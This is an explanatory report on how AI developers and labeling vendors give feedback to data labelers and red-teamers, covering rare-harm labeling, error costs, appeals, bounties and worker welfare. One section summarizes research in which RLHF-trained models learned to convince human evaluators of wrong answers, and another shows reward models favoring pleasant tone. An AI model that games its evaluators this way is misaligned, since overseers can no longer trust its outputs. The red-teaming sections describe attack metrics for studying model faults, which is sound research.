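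Whoever hears an appeal needs the power and the knowledge to change the result. Many of the call-center managers barely understood how the software produced its scores. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer who lacked that expertise had marked down their work. Rather than properly consider an appeal, managers advised workers to raise their average by producing more good work.

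Workers also have to know that they can appeal. *T&FS*, a web page for the UK Communication Workers Union's members in telecoms and financial services, reports a 2024 survey in which 79.3 percent of respondents were unaware of new technology at work and of their ability to challenge it. A vendor could solve this by including the name of the person who reviews appeals and a deadline for the answer in every message warning workers that they may lose work.

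Pay during the review may matter as much as the review itself. At the median wage and hours in the US survey, $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, a labeler suspended for three months would lose about $5,700. Even if she won her appeal, it would be too late to pay the rent she had missed. If the vendor keeps paying her until someone has reviewed her case, it has a reason to review it quickly. In the meantime, it could move her to practice items so that doubtful labels don't reach the client.

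## Feedback on safety labels when harmful cases are rare

Most chatbot conversations are harmless, so a labeler who checks them for harm can be right nearly every time without finding any. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are harmful. Paul marks all 1,000 safe and scores 98 percent. Nadia catches 18 of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 40 safe ones, so she scores 95.8 percent. If their vendor reports only accuracy, Paul looks like the better labeler even though he missed every harmful conversation.

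Nadia could beat Paul's score by raising her threshold for marking a conversation harmful. If her discrimination stays the same, her accuracy peaks at 98.9 percent by the signal detection formulas. At that threshold, she catches about 12 harmful conversations and raises about 3 false alarms. Her score is three points higher, but she misses eight harmful conversations instead of two.

Correcting every mistake could push her the same way. Of her 42 errors, 40 are false alarms, so she would read "that was safe" 20 times as often as "that was harmful". She might reasonably conclude that she flags too often.

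If harmful conversations are as rare among the gold questions as they are in the real work, the test is a poor measure of how often a labeler misses them. With 50 questions, more than a third of tests would contain no harmful conversation. Even 20 harmful conversations give only a rough estimate. Nadia caught 18 of 20, and the 95 percent interval for the share she would catch in the long run is about 70 to 97 percent.

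### How rarity changes people's judgments

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50 to 1 percent in 2005, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent. In 2007 they had people search simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that misses increased considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50 to 2 percent. The main cause was a change in people's thresholds.

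*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every item. Caruso and colleagues think this is because most of that feedback confirms that no target was there.

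Feedback that summarized a whole block of items had no reliable effect on the shift, though all six results for summaries came from one publication. This tentatively favors periodic reports for labelers. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift of 1.8 may be too high.

Without feedback, people can drift the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students decided whether colored dots were blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call purple dots blue. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this, and neither did asking and paying them to stay consistent.

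The 2021 experiment by Lyu and colleagues produced both effects with the same dots. They tested 60 Mechanical Turk workers and analyzed the answers of 51. When the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent, workers called fewer dots blue if they got feedback after each answer, and the same workers called more dots blue without it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and start saying "yes" more, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and say "yes" less.

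Feedback can also keep affecting labelers after it stops. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), people looked for abnormal blood cells, which made up half of the images at first and a fifth later. Feedback made both novices and medical professionals less willing to call a cell abnormal once such cells were rare, though the professionals changed less. Novices who received feedback in the first round remained less willing in the next, even though half of the cells were abnormal again and the feedback had stopped.

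### Short bursts of frequent targets

In another of the 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted the search for rare weapons with a short block in which half the bags contained a weapon. People got feedback only during that block. They missed fewer weapons afterwards, when weapons were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated this with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Some students also got feedback on a block of 50 displays, 25 of which contained a T. Others got feedback on 50 displays scattered among the ordinary ones, all containing a T. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

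The benefit depended on which letter the added displays contained. When students searched for both T and O but every added display contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter. In a later experiment, 80 percent of the added displays contained one letter and 20 percent the other. Detection of the common letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could have been due to chance. Detection of the common letter improved even when students got no feedback on the added displays, so seeing more targets seems to matter more than being corrected.

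Airports already do something similar. Software adds fake images of weapons to scans of travelers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they catch one. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that airports with this system detected more threats than airports without it, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

### Do these effects apply to text?

In one experiment by Levari and colleagues, people read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether to allow each one. After unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Labelers who get no feedback may similarly start flagging milder replies as each new version of a chatbot produces fewer harmful ones. The measured rate of harm could then stay level while the real rate falls. A developer can check for this by mixing some conversations from the first month into later work and seeing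 whether labelers still give them the same labels.

The evidence that feedback raises the threshold comes from visual tasks. The effect may well extend to text, because the explanation involves what people expect rather than what they see, but its size for safety labels is unknown. Harmful requests are also less distinct than letters. Becker and colleagues point out that their task left little room for false alarms. But a labeler who expects more harm can easily see it in an innocent question about medicines.

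People searching pictures miss some targets because they never look at them. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, such misses fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent of the displays with a target when the researchers added known targets. A labeler can easily read all of a two-sentence reply but may stop reading a 40-message conversation before the harmful part. The findings from visual search may therefore apply best to long transcripts.

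### Feedback that weighs misses and false alarms

The developer can replace accuracy with the cost of the mistakes:

cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm).

Suppose the developer considers one miss as bad as 20 false alarms. The table shows the results for Paul and Nadia, and what Nadia's results would be if she adjusted her threshold to maximize her accuracy on the mix of conversations she sees.

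| Labeler | Harmful caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, who always says "safe" | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 400 |
| Nadia now | 18 | 40 | 95.8% | 80 |
| Nadia, aiming for accuracy | 12 | 3 | 98.9% | 163 |
| The same, with 50 harmful gold questions added | 15 | 8 | 98.7% | 108 |
| The same, with as many harmful conversations as safe ones | 19 | 64 | 93.5% | 84 |

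Nadia's threshold is already close to the best one at this ratio, so the developer should tell her to keep it. She also does better than Paul at any ratio above about 2.2, so the developer can see who is more useful without knowing the exact ratio. The ratio should still vary with the kind of harm. Failing to flag instructions for a weapon is worse than failing to flag an insult, and a false alarm about a medical question may teach the model to refuse people who need help.

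The last two rows show how added harmful gold questions can themselves change a labeler's threshold. Adding fifty raises the share of harmful conversations she sees from 2 to 6.7 percent, so she catches more of the real ones. If half of what she sees is harmful, she flags slightly too many conversations, and the added false alarms outweigh the benefit of the extra catches. These figures assume she adapts perfectly to the mix, which real people may not do.

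The developer therefore has to convert test results back to the normal mix. If Nadia misses 5 of 50 harmful gold questions and flags 2 of 50 safe ones, her miss rate is 10 percent and her false alarm rate is 4 percent. The developer could tell her, "In 1,000 typical conversations, you would miss about 2 of the 20 harmful ones and flag about 39 safe ones. We consider one miss as bad as 20 false alarms, so please don't flag fewer conversations." The test needs safe gold questions too, or labelers will learn that every test item is harmful.

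It would make sense to start a session with a short practice block with many harmful cases and full explanations, and then use hidden gold to measure misses and false alarms during ordinary work. The practice cases should cover each kind of harm the developer cares about, because practice on weapons questions may not help labelers recognize replies that encourage self-harm. Harmful examples can also distress labelers, which is a reason to keep the block short.

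No experiment has tested this whole scheme on labelers. The nearest evidence comes from *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), in which rewarding people for finding rare targets reduced the effect. False feedback has also reduced it. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated reports of misses made people flag too many cases instead of too few. A developer shouldn't copy this, because a labeler who is told about misses she didn't make can't learn where her real mistakes are.

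Weighting errors unequally also changes what a label means. If a missed harmful item counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, a labeler should flag anything with more than about a 5 percent chance of being harmful, and most of the borderline items she flags will be safe. That works if "harmful" sends the conversation to a reviewer. If the labels go straight into training, the developer should add a "possibly harmful" option or ask for a probability, and apply the weights later.

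### Wrong answers that labelers approve

Labelers who judge whether an answer is correct can also miss faults, and training the model can make them miss more. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and labelers approve 90 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones, or 65 percent overall. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that labelers approve 64 percent of them, overall approval rises to 77 percent. The developer would see this as progress even though the model is right no more often.

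In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers about a long text or solutions to programming problems. Training on human approval made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The models are now old, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more errors.

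More recent work suggests that automatic checks have related weaknesses. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons. In 26 percent of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human labeler had rejected. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made it disagree with people more. A developer who uses such a model to look for human mistakes may therefore replace the labelers' bias toward pleasant writing with the model's own.

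Wrong approvals are most dangerous when the labeler is confident. If she marks an answer as uncertain, the developer can send it to someone else, but an answer she is sure about usually goes straight into the training data. The feedback she receives should report her confident wrong approvals separately, for example: "You were certain about 40 answers that you approved, and 6 of them contained a false claim." It should also name the check that would have exposed the error, such as opening the cited source or running the code. Just telling her to be more skeptical may lead her to reject correct answers.

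### Correcting the data instead of the labeler

A developer can also correct for a labeler's errors afterwards, without giving her feedback. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method for doing this with preference labels. The method uses the Dawid–Skene procedure to estimate how often each labeler recognizes each true answer (A is better, B is better, or a tie), and averages the three rates into a reliability score. It then gives a comparison more weight in training when reliable labelers agree about it.

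The weight for each comparison is ½(tanh(s) + 1), where s runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. If five equally reliable labelers agree, the weight is 0.88. If they split three to two, it is 0.51, so a contested comparison still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

The method usually improved the trained models. One model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, but another's fell from 78.2 to 77.1. Dropping the comparisons that labelers felt least sure about raised the first model's rate only to 45.2 percent, so labelers' confidence indicated quality, but less well than the method did.

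Huang and colleagues tested only helpfulness labels. This kind of reliability score has one advantage for safety work, because it counts each true category equally. With two categories, Paul would score 50 percent and Nadia 93 percent. But the scores were unstable for people who had labeled few items, and those people received most of the very low scores. A developer can tolerate this instability more easily when using the scores to weight labels in training than when using them to tell a labeler she is unreliable.

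The method can also miss rare harm. Suppose three labelers as good as Nadia read a conversation and only one marks it harmful. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that it is harmful is about half a percent, so the method will treat it as safe. That is usually right, but if the other two overlooked the same coded request for a poison, the method has discarded the one correct label. On one of the two datasets, the method also raised the share of comparisons treated as ties from 12 to 29 percent and dropped all the ties from training. In safety data, those ties may be the cases that most need a person's attention.

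**Second review** is better for such cases. A reviewer who reads the 58 conversations Nadia flagged can remove most of her 40 false alarms. Finding her two misses is harder because they are among the 942 conversations she marked safe. A random check of 100 of those has about a one-in-five chance of including at least one miss. If a second labeler as good as Nadia independently reads everything and the developer accepts a flag from either, expected misses fall from 2 to 0.2, but false alarms nearly double to 78. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read every image.

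Models can help choose which labels to review. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the comparisons. It agreed with the human labelers on 86 percent of pairs where the reward model's preference matched theirs both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34 percent of pairs where the reward model's preference differed from theirs both times. A developer could send a reviewer the pairs where both models disagree with the human labeler. The models may share a mistake, so their agreement alone doesn't justify changing the label.

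**Removal** is appropriate for labels that carry no information, such as Paul's or those of someone who clicks at random, but not for labels that reflect honest disagreement. Someone else then has to label the conversations whose labels were removed.

Feedback is worth its cost when the labeler will stay long enough to use it and her mistakes follow a pattern that a rule or an example can fix. If she has left, or if her bias is consistent and the developer has plenty of her labels, weighting her labels is cheaper. If one missed case could cause serious harm, the developer should pay for a second review regardless.

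If the developer has been weighting a labeler's labels to correct for her tendency to flag too little and then tells her about it, she may start flagging more. The old weighting would then overcorrect her new labels, so the developer has to re-estimate her error rates from work she did after the feedback.

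## Feedback for red-teamers

When a labeler marks a reply harmful, the developer can compare her answer with a guideline or a gold label. Red-teamers search for faults that nobody has listed yet, so most of their work can't be checked this way. A red-teamer who finds nothing may have searched badly, or there may have been little to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because faults often escape notice, especially when the team has limited access or resources.

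Red-teamers also judge whether the model's answers are harmful, and a developer can test those judgments the same way it would test a labeler's. Their search for harmful answers needs different measures.

### Four measures in place of accuracy

The success rate is the share of a red-teamer's attempts that produce harmful behavior. Severity is how much damage that behavior could do in real use, perhaps scored from 0 to 4. A finding is novel if the developer didn't already know about the fault behind it. Coverage is the number of kinds of harm the red-teamer has tested for, including those where she found nothing, since a serious attempt that fails is also informative.

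Suppose Vera and Samir each make 60 attempts. Vera keeps using slightly different versions of one attack the developer already knows. Samir tries many different attacks.

| | Vera | Samir |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Success rate | 83% | 8% |
| Average severity of successes | 2 | 3 |
| Faults new to the developer | 0 | 5 |
| Kinds of harm tested, of 10 | 1 | 7 |

A ranking by success rate puts Vera far ahead, although she has told the developer almost nothing new. It also discourages her from changing her approach, because trying something uncertain would lower her rate.

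The developer could instead award points equal to the severity of each new fault, and halve the points with each further version of the same fault. Samir would earn 15 points and Vera none. Even if Vera's fault had been new, her fifty versions would have earned less than 4 points in total (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on). The first few versions deserve some credit because they show that the fault wasn't a fluke. Someone still has to decide whether two attacks expose the same fault, and red-teamers should be able to contest that decision.

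Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose one red-teamer finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second found a third of the first's faults, so her 10 are probably about a third of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together they have found 18, which leaves about 12. The number remaining is probably higher, because both people are likely to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

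### Anthropic's 2022 study

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowd workers attacked Anthropic's early models 38,961 times. The workers chose their own topics, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of the model's two answers. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. By their own ratings, about 35 percent of the attacks succeeded.

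The researchers also used a reward model trained on the workers' choices to score the conversations. Its scores broadly followed the self-ratings, but attacks with the same self-rating often got very different scores.

Three other people then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. After correction for chance, agreement among these reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. One reviewer's verdict is therefore often a matter of opinion, and a developer that sends it to a red-teamer should at least include the reviewer's reason.

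About 50 people produced some 80 percent of the attacks, more than 600 each, while the others produced fewer than 30 each. The habits of a few people therefore shaped most of the data, and advising one of them to try other kinds of attack would have changed the dataset far more than advising anyone else. Some workers were also much better at the task than others. Because some models were harder to attack, the researchers had to adjust for the models each person had faced to estimate these differences fairly.

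A few workers produced poor output by reusing one request with different words filled in, which Ganguli and colleagues blame on the incentive to finish as many paid tasks as possible. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code from the models, although the models had learned from code, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have told workers such attempts were welcome. Scoring workers low on coverage would have penalized them for an omission in their instructions.

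### Instructions and assessment since 2022

Developers still give red-teamers very different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. Some instructions named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories, while others never defined harm. Red-teamers had from thirty minutes to two weeks.

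The researchers then varied the instructions in 22,500 simulated attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. But the attackers were AI models, and all the instructions came from five templates, which also differed in other ways. The experiment is therefore a weak reason to withhold definitions from human red-teamers, who need to know which definition a rejected finding failed to meet.

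Narrow instructions can also limit what people look for. One red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) was on a team that worked from an assigned list of keywords, and even the team's discussions stayed within that list. A measurement of that team's coverage would therefore mostly reflect which keywords were assigned.

OpenAI gives red-teamers open-ended instructions to discover new risks and more structured ones to test known risks, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Red-teamers usually record the conversation, the kind of harm, the level of risk and why they chose that level. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the behavior and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they consider writing one or changing how the model should behave.

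Staff should tell a red-teamer which of these decisions they reached about her finding. If the policy allows the behavior, she can look elsewhere, but if no policy covers it, she has found a gap. GPT-4o testers, for example, discovered that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and their data helped OpenAI build safeguards. A scoring system that counted only violations of existing policies could miss a discovery like that.

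Researchers still rely heavily on success rates. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported a success rate, while only 11 measured the diversity of attacks. Many of these papers used automated attacks, so the figures don't show how employers assess human red-teamers.

### Instant feedback from the model

A red-teamer's fastest feedback is the model's answer, which usually shows within seconds whether an attempt worked. A developer can add an automatic harm score, but such scores are often wrong about the cases that matter most. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 answers, 48 of which a researcher had judged to be successful attacks. The evaluators disagreed on 39 of those 48.

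OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5.6 percent of the answers, close to the 4.6 percent that the researcher counted as successes. But only 13 of the 58 answers it flagged were among those successes. Many of the rest were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A red-teamer guided by the filter's individual scores would have received credit for refusals and lost it for real findings. These comparisons rest on one researcher's judgment, and another person might have counted different answers as successes.

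Even accurate instant feedback can narrow a red-teamer's search, since people may keep returning to whatever worked last time. The best evidence comes from projects in which people wrote test questions against a live model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a website where people tried to write items that a model would get wrong. They saw the model's response at once and could check which words had influenced it. The researchers warned that people might focus too much on one weakness of that model.

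*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment on this kind of work. Some crowd workers wrote questions about short passages without a model, while others tried to fool one of two models. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and the second group got another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The second group's questions required numerical reasoning more often. Models trained on those questions usually did better on other questions designed to fool models, but worse on 12 varied outside test sets.

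Keeping only the questions that fooled the model seems to have done more damage than trying to fool it. The researchers trained the RoBERTa model on three equal-sized sets of questions and tested it on ordinary questions.

| Training questions | Ordinary questions answered exactly right |
|---|---|
| Written without a model | 51.0% |
| Random sample from people trying to fool a model | 50.6% |
| Only those that fooled the model | 41.4% |

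The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a larger set of ordinary questions to the training data. Two other models showed a similar pattern.

There is a case for paying red-teamers for serious attempts and keeping records of the ones that fail. *Models in the Loop* (2021) describes a project that offered a bonus for trying to beat the model but also accepted questions that failed. Models trained on the resulting data were better than those trained on ordinary questions, though the training sets were small.

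The problem may grow as models improve. *Beat the AI* (2020) found that models trained on questions written to beat stronger models did progressively worse on ordinary questions. All of these experiments used models that are now old, and the workers were writing reading-comprehension questions rather than looking for harm. The experiments also measured the resulting data, not whether each person's attempts became more alike. Red-teamers probably converge on what beats the model they are attacking, but these studies don't show how strongly.

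Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models and keeping items from earlier rounds in later tests. In one of their projects, people who edited a real product or service review produced more varied sentences than people who started from scratch. A developer could likewise give a red-teamer a realistic user situation to start from, occasionally switch her to another model, and suggest kinds of harm that few people have tested.

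### Contests and bounties

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judges had to change the rewards during the event.

The judges wanted evidence that the model systematically fell short of its documentation, but most people sent in single bad answers. To keep them interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. People then mass-produced examples of one common type, which isn't surprising, because the $500 bounty pays better per hour only if proving a systematic flaw takes less than ten times as long as finding a $50 example. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying the small bounty for that type.

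The early rejections frustrated one security engineer, as did the change in the rules. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic flaws and eventually earned $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments. They also found that repeated feedback, both electronic and in person, helped people write better reports. The event had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from feedback rather than money or practice.

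Bounties reward results well but provide an unreliable income. The DEF CON payments averaged about $15 per participant. That may be fine for enthusiasts at a conference, but someone who red-teams for a living needs to be paid for her time, with bounties on top for new and serious faults.

Leaderboards are riskier. Kiela and colleagues hoped that volunteers would enjoy ranking high on a list of people who had fooled models, but in Barankay's experiment low ranks drove paid crowd workers away. A list that counts successes also rewards people like Vera.

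McGregor and colleagues suggest a public leaderboard of reports, which would show people what the judges accept, and perhaps what they reject, without having to rank anyone. The reports might also teach people who want to misuse the model, a danger Ahmad and colleagues raise about publicizing red-team findings in general. A developer could show the reports only to approved red-teamers, or publish them only after fixing the faults.

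### Disturbing material

A red-teamer who is told that her findings are too mild can most easily improve her score by producing something more disturbing. The main studies of red-teamers' welfare don't test how often criticism has this effect, but they suggest that red-teamers can find even success distressing.

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated, labeled or red-teamed content and interviewed 22. They found that red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red-teaming, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

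Other red-teamers seem to enjoy the work. Ganguli and colleagues report that theirs did, and that the people who reviewed the attacks felt little distress, rating how upset they felt at 0.31 out of 4 on average. But that average comes from 49 optional responses by 15 reviewers, and the most upset reviewers may not have answered.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists possible protections for red-teamers, including warnings, breaks, mood monitoring and letting them choose or refuse topics. Refusing a topic shouldn't lower a red-teamer's coverage score, for example if she avoids self-harm prompts because of her own history. The developer can measure coverage across the whole team and assign the missing topic to someone willing to take it.

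Workers in Zhang and colleagues' study disliked having their productivity measured only by hours or volume, and were more open to measures that also included the severity of the material. A developer could use severity to reduce workloads, so that someone who spends the morning on violent material has less to do in the afternoon. Ganguli and colleagues paid their reviewers by the hour because quotas can add to the stress of seeing harmful content.

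*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) recommends varied assignments, peer support and time to talk about how the work felt. It also suggests routines that help red-teamers leave a malicious user's point of view behind, as actors do after playing a disturbing character. Most of this advice comes from other professions and is untested with red-teamers. The evidence for peer support comes from content moderators. Among them, talking to colleagues was associated with less distress, but using mental health services was not.

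Pendse and colleagues also recommend telling red-teamers what their work has changed, which several people in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted to know. A message could read: "You reported 12 faults this week, and 4 were new to us. One of them led us to change how the model answers questions about medicine doses. We have enough examples of the other three and don't need more extreme ones. Few people have tested the model in Polish, if you would like to try that next."

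## What platforms, vendors and laboratories tell labelers, and what the law requires

Platforms differ in how much they tell labelers about their mistakes. Some have shown labelers the correct answer and the reason for it, while others give only a score or close accounts without explanation. Workers' complaints about unclear metrics suggest that many labelers never learn how their employer judges them. Labelers in the European Union are gaining legal rights to some of this information, but as of early December 2026 most member states had not yet written the newest of those rights into national law.

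### Approval rates, test questions and reviewers

*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) describes the entry requirements and trial tasks that requesters use to pick workers and check their output. The most familiar requirement on Mechanical Turk was the approval rate, the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Many requesters admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent.

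Suppose a worker has had 960 of 1,000 tasks accepted, a rate of 96 percent. If one requester then rejects a batch of 20, her rate falls to 94.1 percent and she loses access to much of the available work. She needs 180 acceptances in a row to get back to 95 percent. The rate also depended on requesters' habits, since a requester who accepted everything unread raised it as much as one who checked carefully. A worker whose task was rejected might get a short comment and could ask the requester to reverse the decision, but Amazon generally stayed out of such disputes.

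Figure Eight, a labeling platform that Appen bought in 2019, used visible gold. Labelers took a quiz of test questions and then got more of them mixed into their work. Anyone who missed one saw the correct answer and the requester's explanation, and could write a note contesting the question. The platform removed people whose accuracy fell below the requester's minimum.

A requester can use records of missed and contested questions to find wrong gold answers. Suppose 20 labelers, each right 80 percent of the time, answer a question with two options. If the gold answer is correct, about 4 of them will miss it. If the gold answer is wrong, about 16 will be marked wrong for answering correctly. A requester who rereads every question that at least half the labelers were marked wrong on would find nearly all the wrong gold answers and reread only about one in 400 of the correct ones. In practice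 she would also have to reread questions that are hard or that many labelers misread in the same way.

Toloka's crowd platform separated teaching from testing. Its training tasks gave labelers hints when they made mistakes, while its control tasks checked their work against known answers without being marked as tests. Requesters set rules that suspended or banned labelers who got too many control tasks wrong. Keeping the two kinds of task separate prevented feedback from revealing the test answers, but suspended labelers didn't learn which of their answers had counted against them.

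Prolific, which began as a site for recruiting research participants, lets researchers refuse to pay only for certain reasons, including failed attention checks, obvious lack of effort and implausibly fast work. The researcher has to give a reason, and the participant can object to the researcher and then to Prolific. These rules protect people with unusual opinions, because disagreeing with the majority isn't grounds for rejection. But they do little to measure accuracy, since an attentive person can still misread a guideline.

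On Scale's Outlier, other contractors review and score many of the tasks. The research group DiPLab and the collective Reversing.Works interviewed 35 European Outlier workers for a study published in October 2026. According to Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, they found that an automated system assigns tasks using data about workers' performance and behavior. A labeler whose scores drop may therefore get fewer tasks without any message to answer or obvious decision to appeal. She could easily mistake this for an ordinary lull in work, because tasks arrive in batches and many workers compete for them.

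CVAT, a widely used labeling tool, gives labelers feedback at the end of each job. According to CVAT's *Immediate job feedback*, the tool compares the labeler's work with reference annotations and shows her the score and the minimum required. She can accept the result, or correct her work and ask for another score, up to a limit that the project's managers set. If she uses all her attempts without reaching the minimum, the rejection is final.

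| Scheme | What is measured | What the labeler learns | What can follow | How she can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, until 2026 | Share of tasks accepted | Each acceptance or rejection, after the requester's review | No pay, loss of access to tasks | Write to the requester |
| Figure Eight, later Appen | Accuracy on test questions | Correct answer and reason, right after a mistake | Removal from the job | Contest the question |
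| Toloka's crowd platform | Accuracy on control tasks | Hints during training, no control answers | Suspension or ban | Write to the requester |
| Prolific | Attention and effort | Acceptance or rejection with a reason, after review | No pay | Write to the researcher, then to Prolific |
| Outlier | Reviewers' scores, performance and behavior | Scores or comments after a review | Fewer tasks, suspension | Appeal to managers or support |
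| CVAT | Match with reference annotations | Score and required minimum, at the end of a job | Correction, then final rejection | Redo the job |

Of the schemes in the table, only Figure Eight's has a built-in way to tell the requester that a gold answer is wrong. On CVAT, a labeler who "disagrees" with the feedback can only redo the job. If the reference annotation is wrong, she may have to copy the mistake to pass.

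CVAT's score doesn't show labelers what to fix, which was also the weakness of the bare percentages in the flower experiment. Labelers could work out the answers by retrying the same items, but the limit on attempts reduces this risk.

### Bloomberg's written explanations

The most detailed advice on feedback comes from the financial data company Bloomberg. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, drew on a workshop with more than 30 experienced Bloomberg project managers. They recommend sending labelers copies of the items they got wrong, with a written explanation that cites the rule or example in the guideline and shows how it applies. If the guideline doesn't cover the case, they advise the manager to consider changing it.

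This advice agrees with much of the evidence about labelers. It directs attention to the task, gives a reason and makes the manager check that a rule exists before calling something an error. Tseng and colleagues also suggest recording when each piece of feedback goes out, so that managers can see whether the labels improve afterwards. However, their advice is based on the managers' ratings of what matters, not on an experiment.

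For tasks that call for personal judgment, they instead suggest that several people label the same items and then discuss with the manager where they agreed and disagreed. Labelers shouldn't work together on such tasks, because that would bias their answers, and managers may need to limit live questions for the same reason. Any guidance from a discussion should go to the labelers in writing.

Two of the recommendations conflict unless managers plan for it. Gold should make up at least 5 percent of the work and look the same as ordinary items, but labelers should also receive copies of their mistakes, which can reveal the gold answers. At 5 percent, a labeler who does 1,000 items answers 50 gold questions. If she gets 80 percent right and receives copies of all her mistakes, she learns the answers to the other 10. Fifty such labelers drawing on a pool of 500 gold questions would together learn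 about 64 percent of the answers, if their mistakes were spread evenly. Tseng and colleagues recommend adding new gold regularly, which helps. Managers could also take the copied mistakes only from randomly chosen ordinary work that a reviewer has checked.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest using the results to rank labelers. This is the weakest part of their advice, because 50 gold questions can't reliably rank people of similar ability, and the experiments on rankings found that ranking workers can drive them away.

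Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, surveyed 298 professional labelers at five companies. The labelers named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. Trouble concentrating came second, at 50 percent.

The researchers then had 156 professionals and 708 Mechanical Turk workers mark instruments in surgical images, using instructions with short text, longer text, or longer text and example pictures. The longer text alone did not improve the results. Adding pictures to it cut severe errors at all five providers, by a median of 34 percent. Compared with the short text, the version with pictures cut the odds of a severe error by 63 percent, so someone who made such an error on 20 percent of images would make one on about 8 percent.

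This effect is larger than most of the feedback experiments found, and it didn't require measuring individual labelers. The task was visual, which may have given pictures an unusual advantage. For text, the equivalent would be worked examples of difficult replies. When many labelers make the same mistake, a vendor should probably try adding examples before telling anyone their error rate.

### What the laboratories have published

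For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept in unusually close contact with labelers. The researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback on their performance. They also monitored how often labelers made the same choices as the researchers. They wanted to avoid a problem from an earlier project, in which labelers had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor.

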